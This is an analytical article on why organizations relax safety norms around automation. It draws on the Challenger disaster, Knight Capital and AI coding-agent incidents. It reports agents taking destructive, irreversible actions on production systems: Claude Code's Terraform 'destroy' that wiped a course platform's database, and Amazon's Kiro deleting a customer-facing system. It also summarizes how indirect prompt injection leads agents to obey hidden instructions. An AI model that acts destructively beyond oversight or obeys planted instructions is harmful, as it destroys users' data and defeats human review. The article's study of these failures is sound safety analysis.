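# Why engineering organizations relax safety norms when new automation arrives

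## Safety norms in engineering and the ways they loosen

A safety norm is a rule or habit, written or unwritten, that an organization follows to prevent harm. For example, a second person checks a change before it takes effect, technicians get only the access their job requires, and engineers run tests away from the systems customers use. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that mature fields developed such norms over decades, often in response to accidents. When new automation takes over work that people did, usually doing it faster, rules that made sense for people begin to look slow or pointless. Organizations then drop some of those rules, work around others, and keep a few on paper only. They are sometimes right to do so, because the danger a rule was meant to prevent may no longer exist.

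### A lost database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, called the state file. Its "plan" command shows the changes it would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes everything on the list.

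Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had recommended a separate one. He then let the agent run both the plan and the apply step instead of reviewing the plan himself. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with him, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it had already begun to apply the plan while Grigorev was still wondering why it contained a hundred new components instead of five or six.

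Grigorev was using a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform started from an empty list and began to build everything a second time. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old file in a compressed archive. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the archive and overwrote the new state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with "destroy", as a neater method than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. By about 11 p.m. the platform's database, network and servers were gone, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS had also deleted the nightly backups when the database was deleted.

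Grigorev bought a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy of the data that he could not see from his own account. Twenty-four hours after the deletion, he had the data back, including 1,943,200 rows in a single table of answers. He called the incident his own fault and wrote that treating planning, applying and destroying as tasks he could delegate had "removed the last safety layer". Nolan (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, with a comment from Grigorev, who still thought that AI assistants were "saving a lot of time". Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Grigorev, though he teaches Terraform and had little to gain from inventing it.

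### What an agent can do on a computer

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands or changing files, as well as to answer questions. The model produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs part of that text as commands and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting that runs until the task is complete or the agent needs an answer from a person. For example, Claude Code might fix a failing test by running the tests, reading the error message, searching for the relevant files, editing them and running the tests again.

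The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the agent can reach. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit, but it has no such undo for databases and other remote systems. Grigorev's agent could therefore do anything to the live platform that he could, and he could not himself reverse the action that caused the damage.

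The main safeguard is action approval, in which a person accepts or rejects each step the agent asks to take. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and the company advised against skipping these requests outside an isolated environment. With auto-approve, an agent acts without asking each time. Grigorev had chosen this setting on a machine that could reach his production system, the live system that customers use.

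### Six norms of software work

Software teams have their own stock of safety norms, and six of them come up again and again in disputes about automation.

| Norm | What it asks for | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Another person checks a software change before the team accepts it. | A mistake goes live because its author cannot see it. |
| Two-person rule | A risky action needs the consent of a second qualified person. | One person's slip, or one person's malice, does the damage alone. |
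| Least privilege | A person or program gets only the access its task requires. | An error or a break-in spreads to systems that had nothing to do with the task. |
| Separation of test and production | Trials run on a copy, away from the production system. | An experiment or a cleanup destroys real data. |
| Staged release | A new version goes to a few servers or users first. | A fault reaches everyone before anyone has seen it. |
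| Tested backups | Someone regularly restores the stored copies to see that they work. | A team learns in an emergency that its copies are missing or unusable. |

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the two-person rule to the protection of money and valuables and finds it today in information technology, aviation and nuclear weapons. The rule does not stop every attack. In 1983, robbers at a warehouse near Heathrow Airport threatened the two guards who each knew part of a vault combination, and left with three tons of gold. NIST's *two-person control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires each person to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". This condition bears on automation because a second signature from someone who cannot judge the action does not meet it.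 The rule also takes time, and the US government's security guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety needs an immediate response.

NIST's official wording of least privilege covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that easily covers AI agents.

By the table's standard, Grigorev's setup had few safeguards left. He worked alone, so nobody else checked anything. The agent had the same access he did, the test and live versions of the platform shared one state file, and he had never tested a restore from start to finish. Afterwards he stopped the agent from executing Terraform commands, began reading every plan himself, turned on deletion protection, stored backups outside Terraform's reach and automated a nightly test restore. He declined other measures.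 He told Rootly that separate cloud accounts for testing and live use would suit a team but were too much overhead for one person, and he knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Ordinary software can do far more damage in less time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to market. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, investigated and set out the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

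Knight stopped using one function of its order router in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had been filled, and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 it installed new code to replace that function and reused the old function's software switch to turn the new code on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers handled orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

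Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that identified the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Then, while trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation. The SEC concluded, in hindsight, that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have averted the whole event. It also named several other missing controls, including a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it and an automatic cap on the firm's total exposure. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013), so no court tested them. Still, the missed server is the kind of mistake a second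 reviewer can easily catch.

Knight did follow one norm from the table, staged release. From 27 July it copied the new code to a few servers at a time, but this did not help, probably because the orders that would have exposed the fault began only on 1 August. A staged release works only if the early stages run under real conditions and someone checks the results. Ten months earlier, Knight had failed to keep test and production separate, and a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million on a Monday morning by continuing to quote prices from leftover test data. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

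### Five things that can happen to a norm

When automation arrives, a safety norm can meet one of five fates. The sorting is a working one, original to this reference.

1. The organization removes the norm. Grigorev, who was his own whole organization, gave up reading each plan before anything changed.
2. People bypass it. The rule stands, but someone switches it off or goes around it, as Grigorev did with the requests for permission.
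3. Nobody applies it to the new tool. Least privilege covers programs as well as people, yet Grigorev's agent could do everything he could. At Knight, other groups had written procedures for installing code, and the group behind the automated router had none.
4. People keep it in form, without attention. An engineer at Amazon, which was then disputing reports that linked its outages to AI-assisted changes, told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".
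5. The organization replaces it with another safeguard.

Safety can remain intact only if the old check is replaced. Otherwise the danger remains while the check is missing or carried out in name only, even if nothing goes wrong for years. A machine that eliminates the danger also counts as a replacement, because its reliability serves the purpose of the old rule. In either case, somebody has to prove that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one, a test that aviation regulators call an equivalent level of safety. An organization may decide, as Grigorev did about separate accounts, that a saving is worth some extra risk. That can be a sound decision, but it is different from claiming that safety is unchanged.

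In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a program blocks actions it classifies as risky and lets the rest proceed without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that the old norm of asking users to approve actions had become a formality, since they approved 97% of requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

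This is the sort of evidence that a replacement needs, but it has gaps. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study. The classifier did better than a person clicking through a long series of requests, but that doesn't establish that it would do better than an alert engineer reading one plan for a live system. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, such as Grigorev's.

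### The evidence and its weak points

Several kinds of evidence bear on why norms loosen and when the loosening does harm.

- Theory, such as Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance (a group's gradual acceptance of a known departure from its own safety standard), can be made to fit almost any accident after the event.
- Accident investigations show how drift works but, as Barkett and colleagues concede of their own cases, not how often it ends in failure.
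- The long records of aviation and medicine cover many changes at once, which makes the effect of any one rule hard to isolate.
- Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in tasks where the participants have little to lose.
- Surveys depend on what people report about themselves, and usage records are partial even for the companies that hold them: Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests from a customer's agent into one session.
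- Incidents with AI agents, in companies and in AI laboratories, become public only when someone discloses them, and nobody counts the uneventful runs.

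## How organizations come to accept a growing risk

Grigorev gave up his safeguards in one evening, but large organizations usually take years, and the people involved seldom think they are giving anything up. The best-documented case is how NASA, the US space agency, treated a rubber seal on the space shuttle. On 28 January 1986 the seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent most of the next ten years working out how NASA's engineers had come to believe the seal was safe enough. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the concept of the normalization of deviance, and her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarizes the book's argument.

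### How the limit moved

Each shuttle flew with two solid-fuel boosters built in segments. At the joints between segments, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping. Engineers had predicted no damage to these rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring.

The group responsible for the boosters looked for the cause, worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal, and decided that it could live with this amount. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, found that the same sequence repeated itself, launch after launch:

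1. An inspection turned up damage that pointed to possible danger.
2. The group officially recorded a raised risk.
3. Engineers analyzed the evidence.
4. The group officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each round started from the limit set in the previous one, so damage that plainly violated the original standard was only slightly worse than damage the group had already accepted.

The pattern of the damage made the risk easier to accept. A flight with erosion might precede several without any, which suggested that a fix had worked. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later, erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, but this describes the early years better than the late ones. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023),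 in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that the primary rings eroded on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger, including 9 of the last 10 but only 5 of the first 14.

NASA formally recorded the danger. From December 1982 it listed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The label meant that the part had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. In July 1985, after gas had reached a backup ring, NASA also placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager then waived the constraint before every remaining flight, although the joint had not been repaired. The Commission concluded that NASA and its contractor first overlooked the flaw in the joint, then left it unrepaired once they knew of it, and finally accepted it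 as a risk of flying.

Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the sequence. She calls one the culture of production. Congress had paid for a shuttle that would earn money by flying often, and managers and engineers both saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary engineering work. The manager of the booster project told her that he spent far more of his time on parachutes than on the rings, because a sunken booster cost much more than an eroded ring.

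The other reason is structural secrecy, her term for the way an organization's structure can hide a problem that nobody is concealing. Top officials knew about the erosion but depended on the booster group to judge how serious it was. Technical arguments that lasted all day at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

### The night before the launch

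On the evening of 27 January, with temperatures of about −1°C forecast for the morning, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended against launching. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the recommendation by telephone. The engineers had rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and had sent their charts without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts that undercut the engineers' argument.

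NASA's reviews were meant to challenge the case for flying, so a team that wanted to launch had to defend its analysis, with numbers, against hostile questions. That night, the people who wanted to stop faced the same questions. They had too few tests to know how the rings would behave below 12°C, and Sedlar and colleagues recount that the leadership did not think this was an adequate reason for delay. Barkett and colleagues describe the result as a reversed burden of proof, because NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe and now the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The lack of tests weakened the engineers' case for delay, when it should have counted against launching.

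Thiokol's representatives then left the line to talk among themselves, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. Nobody at the other two sites learned that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting the launch to be off. The engineers had the data they needed, although many of them said afterwards, "we didn't have the data to convince NASA". On the night, nobody thought to plot temperature against damage for all the earlier launches. Two investigators with no engineering background did so after the accident, and the chart showed a clear link.

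Vaughan criticizes everyone for following the usual procedure in an unusual situation. It is sensible to demand rigorous numbers from someone who wants to launch, but she thinks the unquantified judgment of experts close to the hardware should have been enough to stop a launch in conditions nobody had tested.

### Conformity or calculation

Vaughan had picked the case as an example of misconduct. The usual explanation at the time was that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center in charge of the boosters, the official verdict was that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. This fits what scholars of corporate crime call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the likely penalty against the gain and break a rule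 when the gain is larger.

To test that explanation, Vaughan compared the three most controversial rule violations with NASA's written procedures and found that all three were permitted. A launch constraint, for example, required an extra review rather than forbidding a launch, and a waiver was the signed record of that review. The Commission had been shocked to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but they also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whatever risk remained. Managers and engineers had agreed on these judgments for years, and the engineers who opposed the last launch had helped to write them. She concluded that the disaster came from mistake and conformity, and that production pressure contributed by shaping what seemed reasonable, without anyone having to decide to gamble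 with lives.

The Challenger records do not refute the amoral calculator explanation in general. Vaughan also cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who studied 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. This suggests that such calculation may be uncommon, but companies may differ from public bodies, and people who weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct have good reason not to write them down.

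The two explanations lead to different remedies. Fines and dismissals make sense against people who calculate that breaking a rule is worth the risk. If Vaughan is right, these penalties do little to prevent a repeat, because a replacement inherits the same schedule, budget and precedents. A compliance check would not have helped at NASA either, since the people there were following the rules.

### Pressure, practice and drift

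Vaughan explains how a group persuades itself to accept a risk. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in the pressures that keep moving the group toward that risk. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. An organization that crosses the first goes broke, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and one that crosses the third has accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first edge, and workers find easier methods to stay away from the second. People also vary their methods a little all the time, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules, and the two pressures steer these variations toward the edge where accidents happen.

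People feel the first two edges every day, in budgets and in tiredness. The third is usually invisible, especially in a system with several layers of protection, because a lapse in one layer has no effect while the others hold. Grigorev's evening fits this pattern: he saved both money and effort, and his untested backups made the danger easy to overlook. Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for stricter obedience could overcome such constant pressures. He preferred to make the third edge visible and to train people to recover when they come near it.

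Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, described how daily practice gradually departs from written rules. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) concerns two American fighter pilots who shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The operation's planners had written rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on every other. On most days the units hardly depended on one another, so the rules looked excessive and each unit adjusted them to its own work. Helicopter crews, for instance, did not switch to the radio frequency that the fighters used in the zone. Snook called this departure from the rules "practical drift". It did no harm until a day when the units did depend on one another and each acted as if the others were still following the rules.

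Software teams drift in much the same way, if the anecdotes in programmer Dan Luu's *Normalization of deviance* are typical. In one, an engineer noticed that a database service was slow and, to spare customers, sent a fix to every machine at once instead of in stages. The fix exposed a hidden fault and caused a worldwide outage. Luu also describes a widely used tool for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. In practice, teams set it to run such a test several times and report a pass if any run passes. New employees are appalled by habits like these, then get used to them, and eventually explain them to the next new employee. Luu does not name most of the companies, so nobody can check how common this is. Still, the database story shows that an engineer can break a safety rule while trying to help customers.

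Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, combined these ideas into a general account in *Drift into Failure* (2011). Organizations short of money and time adapt in small steps, and as Barkett and colleagues put it, each step makes the next one easier to rationalize. One of Dekker's main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 with 88 people aboard after a badly worn screw in the tail failed. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing such screws every 300 to 350 flight hours. With the regulator's acceptance, the airline lengthened the interval to about 2,550 hours through several extensions, none of which looked reckless compared with the one before.

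The theories overlap, but a manager who relies on them has to know which kind of loosening to look for. An auditor can find the kind Snook describes by comparing practice with the rulebook. At NASA and Alaska Airlines, the official limits themselves had changed, so an auditor would have had to ask what they used to be and why someone changed them.

### What an uneventful record is worth

All these accounts give a large role to reasoning from past success. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, who compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where the fact that "the first shot got off safely is little comfort for the ...". Vaughan objects that nobody at NASA reasoned so crudely, since engineers analyzed the damage each time. But she agrees that successful flights strengthened their confidence in the analysis,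 and it is possible to calculate how much confidence the flights justified.

If an operation fails with probability *p* each time, independently of other runs, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

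The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. At 95% confidence, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12%, or one flight in eight or nine. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 and management at about 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights in a row had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a nearly 100% chance if management was, so the record gave almost no help in choosing between the estimates. To support management's figure by flight record alone, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches. It had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

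The same calculation applies to someone who lets an AI agent work unsupervised and sees nothing go wrong. The last column assumes a team that runs 1,000 sessions a month.

| Sessions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten months |

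Three hundred good sessions feel like a lot of experience, but they are still consistent with ten failures a month. That figure is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. A team may also have other grounds for confidence, such as the developer's tests or other customers' experience, but its own clean record can't rule out a rate that high. Ten failures a month would be a nuisance if each were a badly named file, but could close a company if each were a deleted database.

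Even this ceiling holds only if the runs are independent and the risk stays constant. The risk was not constant on Challenger's last flight, which launched in near-freezing weather. Earlier launches in warmer weather had revealed little about how the rubber seals would behave at that temperature. The ceiling also holds only if people can tell a clean run from a bad one. *Feynman's Challenger appendix* describes erosion of the seals as "not what the design expected". By that standard, the seals had already fallen short on 14 of the 24 flights that NASA counted as successes.

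Both assumptions are weak for AI agents. A new model version may fail more or less often than the old one, or at different tasks, and sessions with the old version are evidence about a system the team no longer uses. The count has to restart from zero unless someone can show that the new version is at least as reliable at the same work. It should also restart when the team gives the agent wider access or harder jobs, as people tend to do once they trust it. Sessions are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If an attacker finds wording that misleads the agent in one session, the same wording is likely to work in many others on the same day.

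### The argument applied to AI agents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay that security researcher Johann Rehberger published on his blog Embrace The Red in December 2025, centers on attackers of this sort. His chief concern is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file, and an agent that reads them carries them out. Because a language model cannot reliably resist this, Rehberger argues, engineers should treat its output as untrusted and put access checks between the model and anything it can affect. Vendors, however, increasingly let the output take effect directly. Usually nothing bad happens, so they and their customers relax further and, in his words, confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

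He points out that vendors warn users that AI can make mistakes while selling them agents that act on their behalf. He lists cases in which agents formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recommended the essay in a post of the same title and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious, well-publicized economic harm.

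A period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety against attackers than it was against cold weather at NASA. Unlike cold weather, an attacker may wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, so a quiet period while agents had little access is poor evidence about a period when they have more.

The essay is less complete as an application of Vaughan's theory. Willison explains deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, which is how most people now use the term, but Vaughan's main finding was that NASA's staff had followed their protocols. Her evidence was a dated series of decisions that changed a written limit. Rehberger gives examples of risky products and explains the incentives persuasively, but doesn't show what standard a given vendor started from or when it changed. Some vendors may never have had a standard, and a company whose controls were loose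 from the start hasn't drifted, though it is taking a risk, perhaps a foolish one.

### Objections from hindsight

Vaughan criticizes the Presidential Commission for hindsight, since anyone who knows how a story ends can find warnings in it. Of the fifteen working engineers on the telephone conference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. It collected the risk charts for the boosters but not those for other parts, which used the same wording. Vaughan tried to avoid this error by going through the decisions in the order people made them, using documents written at the time and the statements of everyone on the call.

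This guards against misreading the booster decisions, but Vaughan still chose the boosters because they had failed. More than 700 other shuttle parts were in the same category of risk. NASA accepted known flaws in many components, and most of them never destroyed anything. It did not accept every flaw, however. It halted flights over a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, and the booster engineers had once delayed a launch by two months. Vaughan replies that NASA stopped when a threat was clear and kept flying when it was ambiguous. That is plausible, but telling which threats were ambiguous is much easier after the accident.

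The harder objection is that no evidence could count against drift. Its proponents can say that practice drifted if people broke the rules, that the rules drifted if people kept them, and that the drift is either complete or still under way, depending on whether an accident has happened. Vaughan sometimes stretches the idea this far. The standard example of amoral calculation is the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw. In an internal memo, Ford valued a human life at $200,000 and found that a redesign would cost more than the expected accidents. Vaughan suggests that this too may have been normalized deviance, because such calculations were normal in the car industry. But if the concept includes deliberate, written calculations, it no longer competes with amoral calculation, the theory she set out to replace.

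Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected for a different reason. "You make us sound like puppets," he told Vaughan after reading her draft. The others she had interviewed corrected small facts and accepted her interpretation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because several were managers whom she clears of misconduct. Vaughan does not claim, however, that nobody is responsible. She supports punishment as a way of holding people to account but doubts whether it prevents the next accident.

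Vaughan abandoned misconduct as an explanation when the documents contradicted it, which partly answers the charge of irrefutability but doesn't show that anything could have made her give up drift. A better answer is that the pattern recurred. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Engineers had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and only months before the accident NASA had downgraded the problem from an anomaly to an "action item". Vaughan, in *System Effects* (2005), adds that NASA strengthened its safety staff after Challenger and later cut it again, partly because a run of successful missions seemed to justify the cuts. The investigators found few differences between the two accidents, but Vaughan worked on their staff, so this was not an independent test of her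 theory.

Sedlar and colleagues looked for wider support by searching four databases in February 2021. They found 147 papers and kept 33 about physical safety in high-risk industries, 14 of them from health care. From these they described a feedback loop in which production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures lead people to take shortcuts. When nothing bad happens, the risk seems smaller and the shortcuts grow. Some of the papers also reported that a new protective measure can make matters worse, because people treat it as a solution and drop older precautions.

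The review is weaker evidence than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined. The reviewers searched for "normalization of deviance" and its close variants, so they found papers by people who already thought the idea applied. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual, with no new data, and the reviewers did not grade the quality of any paper. The review shows that people in many industries find the concept useful, but it does not establish how often deviance becomes normal or how often harm follows when it does.

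Better evidence would come from records made before an accident. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Robin Dillon and others counted the anomalies that NASA reported on each shuttle mission. The number of reports fell before both disasters. Dillon's group thinks staff no longer thought familiar problems were worth reporting, but reports also fall when engineers fix problems, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

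The reason for each change would distinguish learning from drift. Suppose an organization writes down its limit and later raises it. If engineers have found out what causes the damage and have tested the part across the conditions it will meet, the organization has learned something and was right to drop the old limit. If the only new fact is another uneventful month, the theory of drift predicts that the limit will keep rising until something stops it. A limit that stayed the same through years of quiet operation would count against the theory. By Vaughan's account, NASA's booster engineers knew that the joints were working but not why.

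## What automation adds, and the case for dropping old rules

Vaughan's account of NASA and Rasmussen's model of pressure both apply even without automation. A machine that takes over people's work also changes the work that remains for them. This change can weaken a safety norm even in an organization with no deadline to meet, and sometimes it also makes the norm unnecessary.

### Bainbridge's ironies

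*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation changes the operator's job, mainly in industrial plants where computers had begun to control processes that people used to control by hand. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

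People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can be used to monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants often tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarks that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

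A computer may also make decisions faster than its operator and use more information. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, it has no good reason to trust the operator's judgment of the computer's decisions.

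Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but one who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make it oscillate. That operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge adds that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, while their successors would not have. The most reliable systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

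Bainbridge collected no data herself, and much of her evidence came from control rooms and cockpit simulators of the 1970s. Companies have since divided work the same way with AI agents. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's essay, describes agents that do office work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. The half-hour limit does not apply directly, because a programmer who answers an agent's requests all day has plenty to look at. The programmer's difficulty is that nearly every request is harmless. Bainbridge's point about speed applies better, since an agent can write code faster than anyone can read it carefully. She thought that if a person must check the details, the computer has to work at a pace and by methods the person can follow, even if that is less efficient, but a company that bought an agent for its speed will be reluctant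 to slow it down.

### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. "Use" is an operator's own choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which includes both automation complacency, in which people watch a machine less closely because it has been reliable, and automation bias, in which they trust its advice, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would help. "Abuse" occurs when designers or managers automate a task without regard for how people will then perform, and it encourages both misuse and disuse.

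False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real danger is. Suppose a program checks an agent's commands, catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, 10,000 commands produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. Anyone who investigates these alarms soon learns to expect a false one, although the program is accurate by most standards. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless command in 10,000, real and false alarms would be about equally common, but it would probably miss more dangerous commands.

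The scheme helps trace some careless behavior to the people who designed the job, but it is less useful for deciding how much reliance on automation is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched it to manual. Switching to manual looks like disuse, but it also gave the operators the practice they would need in an emergency. Parasuraman and Riley concede that differences between people make it hard to predict who will use automation and when.

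### Spending a safety gain on speed

People may also respond to a safer machine by taking more risks. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, argued in 1975 that when US regulators made cars safer for the people inside, drivers took more chances, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and other road users offset the lives saved. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing that people adjust their behavior to keep their risk at a level they are willing to accept, much as a thermostat maintains a room's temperature. If he was right, safety equipment cannot lower the accident rate for long unless people also lower the level of risk they accept.

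The evidence supports a weaker claim. In Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. But as US states made seat belts compulsory, each additional percentage point of use saved an estimated 136 lives a year, with no clear rise in deaths outside the car. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures, while several other researchers had found that belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths in crashes. Peltzman later called his paper "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, but maintained that his critics accept that drivers offset some of the safety gain and dispute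 only how much.

Compensation seems most likely where people notice the extra protection and gain something by taking more risk. Both conditions hold for software teams, because a more reliable agent lets them accept more changes or give it harder work. If an agent makes half as many serious errors per change, and the team accepts three times as many changes, serious errors rise by 50%. The team may reasonably think the extra output is worth it, but its customers, who share the damage, may disagree.

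### Rules written for people

A safety norm can also fail the day automation arrives, before anyone becomes careless or greedy. Many safety rules specify what a person must do, and nobody has decided how they apply to a program acting on that person's behalf.

Amazon's cloud division seems to have had this problem in December 2025, when its coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions as the operator. In that incident and another, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally required. Amazon replied that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that AI's involvement was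 a coincidence and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

Even if Amazon is right about the permissions, the two-person rule perhaps should still have applied. If the engineer and the agent count as one operator, the agent's proposal and the engineer's consent can look like two opinions, even though only one person has considered the change. This would not meet NIST's definition of two-person control, which requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect procedure.

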